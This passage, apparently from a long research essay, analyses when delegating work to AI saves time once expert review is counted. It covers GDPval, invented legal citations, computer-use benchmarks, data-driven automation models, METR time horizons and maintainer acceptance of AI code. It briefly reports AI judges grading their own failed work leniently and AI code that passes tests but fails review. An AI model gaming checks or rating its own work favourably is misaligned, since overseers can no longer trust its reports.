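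Missed errors are more dangerous because they make delegation look better. Suppose each review takes 30 minutes and the reviewer misses a quarter of the bad reports. Nobody redoes those, so the average time falls from 78 minutes to 66. But one in ten of the reports that the firm sends out is now bad. If *m* is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer misses, and each one later costs the equivalent of *L* minutes, delegation pays only when

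*R + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL] < H*

Delegation loses time overall here if each missed report leads to more than nine hours of extra work. A firm that measures only the hours its staff spend will reward its least careful reviewers.

### How long do experts take to review AI's work?

OpenAI's *GDPval* estimates all three quantities in the rule. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, including film editors, estate agents and compliance officers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and models. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so the comparison was not perfectly blind.

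By the professionals' own estimates, these tasks took an average of 404 minutes. Reviewing a model's work took 109. By the simple rule, then, delegation saves time only if the model's work is acceptable at least 27% of the time. OpenAI counted it as acceptable only when the grader preferred it to the expert's:

| Model | Work preferred to the expert's | Speed without review | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
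|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The speeds are relative to an expert working alone. In the fourth column, the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it fails. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds. Without review, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert, but it is only 1.12 times as fast once the expert has checked its work and redone the failures. The cost saving shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

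Repeated attempts increase the time a model saves or loses. An acceptable result takes an average of *R/p* minutes of review, which is less than *H* when *p* > *R/H*, the same condition as before. GPT-4o falls below this threshold, so every further attempt adds to the loss.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because work can be good enough to use without being better than an expert's. When other experts examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost, only about 29% of their ratings described it as unfit for use. In 23% they preferred GPT-5's version, so some of the original rejections may have been mistakes. But about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and OpenAI's calculation leaves out the harm those would cause. The tasks also came with unusually full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original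 length, closer to what a busy manager might write.

Models have improved a great deal since the original study, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 84.9% of a model's work were acceptable and review still took 109 minutes, delegation would take about 170 minutes on average, making it 2.4 times as fast as an expert working alone. As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Even with a perfect model, delegation would be only 3.7 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking.

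Newer results mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, for a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 266 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 82% of comparisons between them. The 84.9% is therefore probably out of date as a measure of the best models. By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, but an Elo rating can't show how often an expert would accept the work.

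### What if a firm skips the check?

A firm that finds review too expensive can leave the task to a person. It can also automate the task and not check the results, which is the possibility that worries Catalini and colleagues. Their model arranges tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1) and gives each one two costs:

*cost to automate = i / K*

*cost to check = wt / S*

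Here *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the wait until the outcome becomes clear, and *S* is the expert's experience. More computing power keeps reducing the first cost. The second, the cost of checking, falls only if outcomes become clear sooner or if reviewers gain experience faster than their pay rises. If a reviewer has four times the experience but charges eight times as much, checking costs twice as much.

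Setting these costs against the worker's wage and the firm's budget for checking produces four zones, shown here with illustrative examples:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching a ledger to a bank statement |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Forecasting what a pension fund will owe in thirty years |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
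| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a trainee surgeon |

As automation gets cheaper, pipe repair could move into the safe zone, because anyone can check the work by turning on the water and looking for drips. Mentoring would move into the risky zone, because its results are slow to appear. A firm might adopt an AI mentor because trainees liked it, and learn years later that those trainees had become worse surgeons.

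The formula for the cost of checking is questionable because it multiplies the wage by the entire time until the outcome is known. For a thirty-year pension forecast, it counts thirty years of an actuary's wages, even though the actuary does other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues defend this as the cost of remaining responsible for the outcome. That makes sense for a partner who signs an audit, but less for an insurer that can spread the risk over thousands of cases.

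How much firms spend on checking also depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert reviewers where regulators or courts make failure expensive, as in healthcare and finance, and to skip review where the losses fall on others.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers sometimes skip checks that take little effort. Language models can produce fake court decisions that look real, and Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions in which a party relied on such material. It listed 486 cases in October 2025, according to Cronkite News (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

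These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The growth may partly reflect judges and opposing lawyers checking more closely. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

By the review-time rule, this check is easily worth doing. If a brief takes ten hours to write and cites 20 cases, spending two minutes looking up each case adds 40 minutes. In the Utah case *Garner v. Kadince*, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT and, as Charlotin records, neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it. The penalty was $1,000. In a California case, Charlotin lists a $2,500 penalty for a lawyer who had not independently verified an AI-drafted motion.

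Penalties of this size may not be enough to make lawyers check AI's work. A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour saves $200 by skipping a 40-minute check. A $2,500 penalty outweighs that saving only if the chance of incurring it is above 8%. Most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, but part of the cost of their mistakes falls on others. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), warned that such mistakes waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

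People without lawyers accounted for 189 of the 324 American cases in the October 2025 count, compared with 128 for lawyers. Someone who has never used a legal database may not know how to look up a citation, or that AI can invent one.

The policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal opinions and training courses. Specialist tools don't remove the need to check either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research systems, though newer versions may do better. It also describes new court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Reading a case to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer than confirming that it exists.

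### Will human checking remain scarce?

Catalini and colleagues assume that people's capacity to check grows slowly, and may even shrink, because reviewers learn by doing the work that AI is taking over. In their model, experience changes at the rate

*practice on real work + simulated practice − dS*

where *d* is the share of experience that fades each year. Suppose someone gains one unit of experience a year from real work and loses 10% of the total. Experience levels off at 10 units. If AI takes over 60% of the practice and nothing replaces it, the level falls to 4, and at the same wage each check costs two and a half times as much.

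This is plausible, and the fall in junior hiring at some companies gives reason to worry. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray repeats one of the paper's examples of progress, that AI's accuracy on a well-known programming test rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. But neither Murray nor the paper offers a comparable measure of how fast people's ability to check is changing. Fewer junior posts today could mean fewer skilled reviewers in ten years, though simulated practice might train reviewers faster.

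The assumption is also partly true by definition. In the model, a check no longer counts as human verification once someone turns it into a test that software can run. The remaining checks are the ones people haven't yet automated, so they depend on human time. It is harder to predict how many will remain. Programmers, whose review queues have grown with the supply of AI-written code, can hand part of the work to automated tests. Someone assessing a pension forecast can test its arithmetic with software, but not its assumptions about how long people will live.

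### Can AI check AI?

Catalini and colleagues call having a second model do the reviewing an illusory solution, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and a second model, checking its work, catches 90% of them, leaving 10. A third model that also catches 90%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the second's, would leave only one. But if half the original errors come from a blind spot that all three models share, and each checker catches 90% of the rest, the first check leaves 55 errors and the second still leaves about 50. The firm may feel very safe after paying for two checks, even though about half the original errors remain.

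The paper represents this problem with a penalty that it assumes is large but does not measure. The finding that AI judges are more lenient towards their own failed work supports the concern. However, in the experiments on puzzles and mathematics problems, a second model improved the answers, which suggests that the penalty varies by task. Yang makes the related point that it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds when a task is as hard to check as to do.

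An AI checker is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes when it has evidence that the first model lacked. A model that searches a legal database for each citation can catch an invented case, even if it would have invented the same one without the database. It may still misread a real case the same way the first model did.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If a model can flag the answers that are likely to be wrong, a firm can have people review only those and accept the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of dividing the work in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy they found automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

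Two habits made human review less useful. People put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, so a firm may gain little by paying them to check those cases. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Once the cases where the AI was confident were automated, showing people its predictions on the rest added almost nothing.

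Dividing work between people and AI can produce more correct answers than either would alone. In an invented example with 1,000 claims, the AI is confident about 700 and right on 98% of those, while people would be right on 90%. On the other 300, the AI is right 60% of the time and people 80%. The AI alone gets 866 right and people alone get 870. Accepting the AI's answers on the 700 and giving people only the other 300 gets 926 right, with less than a third of the human work.

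Fact-checking suits this approach because each claim gets a verdict and the AI can attach a level of confidence to it. A legal brief suits it less well, because it contains hundreds of judgements and a model may present an invented case as confidently as a real one. The method would also miss the 14 confident mistakes in the example, which may be acceptable when sorting online claims but not when deciding which patients to send home. A firm that uses it should still have people check a random sample of the confident answers without seeing the AI's verdicts, or it will not notice if accuracy falls from 98% to 90%.

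## How much does it matter that the work is already digital?

A firm can only hand a task to AI if software can reach whatever the task depends on. People often sort jobs into digital and physical ones for this reason, but "digital" can mean at least four things:

- **Output:** the finished work is a file, such as a drawing or a court brief.
- **Tools:** software can operate the programs and equipment that the work requires.
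- **Information:** what the worker needs to know is on record somewhere that a model can read.
- **Past work:** earlier examples survive in a form that developers can use for training.

A job can meet one of these conditions and fail another:

| | Structural engineer | Litigator | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Drawings and calculations are files | Briefs are files, but cross-examination is not | Notes are files, but a clean dressing is not |
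| **Tools** | Software can run the design programs but cannot open up a wall | Software can search legal databases and file documents | Software can update the chart but cannot turn a patient over |
| **Information** | Old plans may not show what the builders changed | The case file may omit what the client really wants | Monitors record a pulse, but perhaps nobody records that a patient seems more confused than yesterday |
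| **Past work** | Firms keep archives, mostly private | Court filings are often public, but advice is confidential | Hospitals hold many charts, which omit most of the hands-on care |

Nursing looks less digital than litigation because so much of its output is physical care. But a nurse's summary of a patient's chart may be easier to automate than a litigator's advice on whether to settle, because the summary draws only on the chart, while the advice may depend on information that isn't in any file.

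### Information that nobody wrote down

Physical work is often easy to separate from the rest of a job. If an engineer needs the thickness of a steel beam, a technician can measure it and enter the number in the file. The engineer knows when that number is missing, and a model would probably detect the gap too.

Unrecorded context is harder to deal with because a file can look complete without it. Suppose a client tells her litigator in a corridor that she would accept half the money to avoid testifying. A model that has read the whole case file but doesn't know about this remark might write an excellent letter rejecting an offer of 60%. A second model checking the letter against the same file would find nothing wrong.

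The more facts a decision depends on, the more likely it is that one is missing from the file. A colleague covering for the litigator would have the same problem and would probably call the client. An AI agent could do that too, if it recognised that it needed to ask.

### Can AI use ordinary office software?

Many office programs were built for people and offer no convenient way for other software to control them. Computer-use agents get around this by working from images of the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes, so they can in principle use any program a person can.

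They have improved very quickly. OSWorld, a standard test, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. In its original 2024 evaluation, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). On a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in September 2025, according to the tracking site gentic.news. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%.

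These tasks take a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, with a median completion time of about 1.6 hours for a person. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, respond to a new message that changes the task, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although the same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

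The agent also earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, and most later results use this more generous measure. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline, with a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% for partial credit and 41.7% for complete tasks, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. Partial credit can exaggerate how useful an agent is, because some tasks, such as filing an expense claim, have little value until they are finished.

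The cost is already close to that of office labour. Steel.dev also lists an agent from Simular that completed 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per completed task. That would pay for 1.6 hours of work by a person who costs $35 an hour. The comparison leaves out the possibly considerable cost of checking which tasks the agent completed.

Specialist software is also becoming less of an obstacle. Agents' Last Exam tests agents in real software on over 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). On a newer version of the test, the data company Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Smaller models may be much worse with unfamiliar programs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of a set of desktop tasks, while a smaller model that had reportedly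 scored 52.3% on another benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, completed only 5.7%.

The remaining failures have more to do with information than with tools. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, and guessed instead of asking the user. They did worst when a task depended on something they had to infer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at asking questions when the answer could change the result. If so, it might learn of the corridor remark by asking the litigator whether the client is willing to testify.

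### Work that trains its own replacement

Developers may be unable to use past work even when it has been saved as files. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that companies rarely share complete workflows, partly because the workflows contain sensitive data. The group's own trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in its test.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, examine what would happen if all work did become training data. In their economic model, doing a task produces the data that later automates it. The output of task *i* is

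*y<sub>i</sub> = ψ<sup>L</sup>l + ψ<sub>i</sub><sup>K</sup>k*

In words, total output is what people produce plus what machines produce. Here *l* is the amount of labour, *k* is the amount of machine capacity, and the two *ψ* terms are the output from one unit of each. A worker's productivity is fixed, but a machine's depends on data:

*ψ<sub>i</sub><sup>K</sup> = f<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub><sup>η</sup>*

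*A<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of data useful for the task, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how well the task turns data into productivity. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that *f<sub>i</sub>* may be higher for tasks that are easier to verify. The returns to data depend on *η*, which lies between 0 and 1. When *η* is 0.2, as in their simulations, doubling a machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data.

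Firms automate a task when

*r / ψ<sub>i</sub><sup>K</sup> ≤ w / ψ<sup>L</sup>*

where *r* is the price of machine capacity and *w* is the wage. In other words, the machine takes over when its cost per unit of output is no higher than a person's. Suppose an insurance assessor costs $40 an hour and handles two claims in that time, so each claim costs $20. If machine capacity costs $4 an hour, the machine takes over once it can handle one claim every five hours. Until then, each claim that the assessor handles adds to the data that will make the machine better. This condition leaves out the costs of checking and of mistakes, so it probably makes automation look cheaper than it is.

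### Does automation ever reach the last task?

In the model, the answer depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is low for structural calculations and site inspections, because a building needs both. It is higher for sales visits and online advertising, because a company can do more of one and less of the other. If data from one task doesn't help with any other, automation approaches 100% of tasks in the long run when

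*σ ≤ 1/η*

With *η* at 0.2, the threshold for *σ* is 5. Among tasks that machines already do, each task produces new data in proportion to its output, which is proportional to *(f<sub>i</sub>D<sub>i</sub><sup>η</sup>)<sup>σ</sup>*, where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the data the task has already produced. If two tasks have the same *f* but one has twice as much data, that task produces only 7% more new data than the other when *σ* is 0.5, so its lead shrinks in percentage terms. When *σ* is 10, it produces four times as much new data and its lead grows.

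When such leads shrink, machines keep getting better at every task for their price, and eventually become cheaper than people at almost all of them. When the leads grow, machine capacity concentrates in the tasks with the most data, and people keep doing some of the other tasks indefinitely, provided tasks differ enough in how well they use data.

Complete automation could still take an extremely long time. With a fixed supply of machines and *σ* below 1/*η*, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

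*t<sup>−η/(1−η)</sup>*

where *t* is time. This is a power law, in which each further halving takes a fixed multiple of the time already passed. If *η* is 0.2, the multiple is 16, so a share that had fallen to 20% after 10 years would take until year 160 to reach 10%. If *η* is 0.5, it would reach 10% in year 20. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but firms would get more value from using them elsewhere. Automation can be much faster at first, because it draws on data that already exists.

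Data from one task may also help with another, as when practice on office work makes an AI system better at programming. If data can spread from every task to every other, even through a long chain of tasks, the model predicts complete automation whatever the value of *σ*.

Uneven spread can still leave some fields far behind. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of data-rich tasks, such as software, whose data mostly helps other tasks in the core. The remaining tasks form a periphery that gets little help from the core, so machines take longer to become good at them. Progress in the core can also raise the productivity that machines need before firms will use them in the periphery. That hurdle is proportional to

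*ψ<sub>C</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>*

where *ψ<sub>C</sub>* is the productivity of machines in the core. If *σ* is 2, a fourfold rise in core productivity doubles the hurdle, because machines become more valuable where they are. If *σ* is 0.5, the same rise cuts it to a quarter, because the economy needs more of the peripheral work to go with the core's cheap output. Rapid progress in software could therefore either delay automation elsewhere or bring it forward.

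Farboodi and colleagues illustrate these results with simulations but do not test them on real jobs or estimate *η* and *σ*. They also assume that all work leaves usable data, that firms share it freely and that it never goes out of date. A law firm cannot freely share its clients' files, and old tax returns become less useful when the law changes. The formula for machine productivity comes from research showing that language models' prediction errors fall steadily with more data. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that using the formula to measure economic productivity is a substantial assumption.

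The slow finish also depends on the model's assumption that the supply of machines is fixed, which poorly describes an economy that is building data centres quickly. If people in the model can invest in more machines and all tasks are alike, automation is complete within a finite time. Simulated practice could also speed up automation, because it produces training data without anyone doing the real job.

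To estimate *η*, researchers could train one copy of a model on 1,000 recorded examples of a task and another on 10,000. If *η* is 0.2, the second copy should produce about 58% more work of acceptable quality with the same amount of computing.

### Recording people at work

Some companies are trying to create the records that the model assumes already exist. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, along with occasional images of their screens (Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). In an internal memo, Meta told employees that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use*, 2026). This closely resembles the process that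 Farboodi and colleagues describe.

Many employees objected. A petition passed 1,500 signatures, and one worker called the situation "very dystopian", according to Quartz (2026). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. The same month, Meta announced it would cut about 10% of its workforce.

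In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta paused the whole programme later that month because potentially sensitive recordings had been visible to other employees. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly. Accounts conflict on whether the recordings ever trained a model, so the programme is good evidence that Meta wanted such data, but not that the data helps.

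These recordings may also miss the most valuable information. They show how people use software, which agents are already learning to do well. A recording of the litigator writing to the other side would include every edit to the letter, but not the corridor conversation that explained it.

Recording conversations would capture more of this context but also be more intrusive. *You Are Being Watched* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, already uses AI to analyse customer calls and score staff against more than 50 criteria, and that employees and unions have raised concerns. The stated purpose is to assess performance, but similar recordings could also train a model. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about the monitoring of freelancers who help train AI on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Scale AI rejects the allegations,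 according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

Clients can be harder to record than employees, because a firm cannot order them to agree and they can take their business elsewhere. AI notetakers already record many meetings, but *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that they capture workplace secrets and complicate consent. A client might reasonably worry that a recording of her conversation with a lawyer could leak or reach the other side. If the litigator had been wearing a microphone in the corridor, the client might never have mentioned that she was afraid to testify.

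## Why did software engineering come first?

Programmers keep much fuller records of their work than litigators or nurses do, because they need those records themselves. A typical software project stores every version of its code, the bug reports, and the discussion behind each fix. This helps AI because the record of a single bug fix can include the problem, the code before and after the change, and the reasons for it.

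Suppose a customer in Los Angeles complains that an invoicing program marks invoices as overdue on the afternoon of the day they are due. The complaint, the code, its history and the error logs are all text, so an AI agent can read them. The agent copies the whole project, or repository, in about a minute. It can then experiment on a copy of the program that customers use, so nobody has to build a simulation. It writes a test that creates an invoice due today in Los Angeles and checks its status at 5 p.m. The test fails, which confirms the bug. The program has been using the date in London, where it is already the next day. The agent changes two lines and runs its new test along with 3,000 older ones. Forty seconds later, it finds that the change fixed the invoice but broke the monthly report, so it tries again.

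When every test passes, the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's code. A programmer reads the changed lines and merges them into the main version. The company releases the result to a few customers first and can restore the old version with one command if something goes wrong.

AI developers can also turn the fix into a training exercise. They restore the project to its state before the repair, give a model the customer's complaint, and use the test to score its attempts. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems of this kind from 12 open-source projects. Programmers write such tests to protect their own projects, so AI developers got them almost for free. In other fields, they have to pay experts to create this kind of check. A law firm's archive, for example, may contain thousands of finished letters but no test that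 can tell good ones from bad.

### What the tests miss

A repair can pass every test and still not be a good one. The customer didn't say which time zone to use when the buyer is in Los Angeles and the seller is in New York. If the agent guesses that it should be the buyer's, its test can show that the program follows the guess, but not that the guess was right.

Good design is even harder to test. Suppose the program compares dates in fourteen places, and the agent corrects only the one behind the complaint. An experienced engineer might move all fourteen comparisons into a single component, which takes longer and passes the same tests. The benefit comes over the following years, whenever someone changes how the program handles dates. Training that scores code only on today's tests gives both versions the same reward.

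Some security faults also escape automated tools, which are best at detecting crashes. For example, a website doesn't crash when customers can see each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as violations of unstated rules about how software should behave. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. AI may therefore help find these faults even without a general automatic check for them.

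The effects of a live system are also harder to undo than changes to its code, since restoring the old version of the invoicing program doesn't refund the late fees the faulty version charged.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI's progress in software is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, calculates it. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. A curve of this type is

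*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The first five estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

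| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

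METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), which is nearly a sevenfold rise each year. The trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model, because a twofold error matters little when the horizon has grown two-hundredfold.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).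 Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

A model with a four-hour horizon may not be able to do half of an engineer's four-hour tasks. METR times people who are new to each project, so an engineer who already knows the code might finish the same task much sooner. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Length doesn't always predict difficulty, either. One of the method's main authors mentions in a note for METR that in an OpenAI test built from paid programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether models could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

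According to the same note, some tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the example curve above, a model with a four-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about five minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates. Automating software work is often worthwhile at much lower success rates because tests screen out many of the failures.

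A more basic limitation is that the tasks behind these estimates have clear instructions and automatic scores. The four features favour such tasks, and AI developers can train models on very similar exercises, so the time horizon probably overstates how well models do ordinary engineering. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are doubtful, because he inferred the METR figures from a different index of AI capabilities and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. But the gap would remain unless the ratios were more than 30 times too high.

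### Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into it, are best placed to judge a change. METR made a first attempt at this kind of judgement in August 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's code for 18 large tasks. The human versions changed more than 500 lines on average. The model did much worse when people judged the whole result than when its code was scored by tests alone.

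In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) had four real maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests written by five models. The problems were much smaller this time, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. Without knowing which changes came from people, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

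Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected good fixes. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a good fix for only one of 27 problems.

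If training mainly improves what tests can measure, scores from maintainers should rise more slowly than scores from tests. They rose more slowly by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when METR counted only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for the idea.

METR does not interpret the gap as a permanent limit. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and successive Claude models had already improved in code quality.

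Imperfect tests can still save a lot of work. Suppose a project has 100 bugs, each of which a programmer could fix in an hour. An agent writes fixes that pass the tests for 70 of them, and maintainers accept half of those fixes after reviewing each for ten minutes. The reviews take about 12 hours and fixing the remaining 65 bugs takes 65, so the total is 77 hours instead of 100. If all 70 fixes were good enough to merge, the total would be 42 hours.

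### Does AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers chose the tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This was surprising because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The later finding that maintainers would reject many such solutions makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

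A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline. When developers worked on something else while an agent was running, it was also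 hard to tell how long either task had taken.

A reanalysis supports the concern about missing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly held back tasks like these, the trial would have missed some of AI's largest benefits.

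More recently, in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to do the same task, making an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either speeds up work compared with using no AI. The task is also particularly well suited to AI because a program's running time is easy to measure.

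### Turning review into proof

Some work that tests handle poorly is becoming possible to check exactly. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

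Programmers had previously looked for crashes in these libraries by fuzzing. A small test program, called a harness, feeds the library huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches what happens. Fuzzing can reveal a crash, but it cannot show that no other input would cause one. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains how the project turned these tests into proofs:

1. Software compiles the library and its harness into a single program.
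2. It combines that program with a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system.
3. From these it generates a precise statement that the test never crashes, with no part written by hand.
4. Claude writes a proof of the statement.
5. A proof checker verifies every step.

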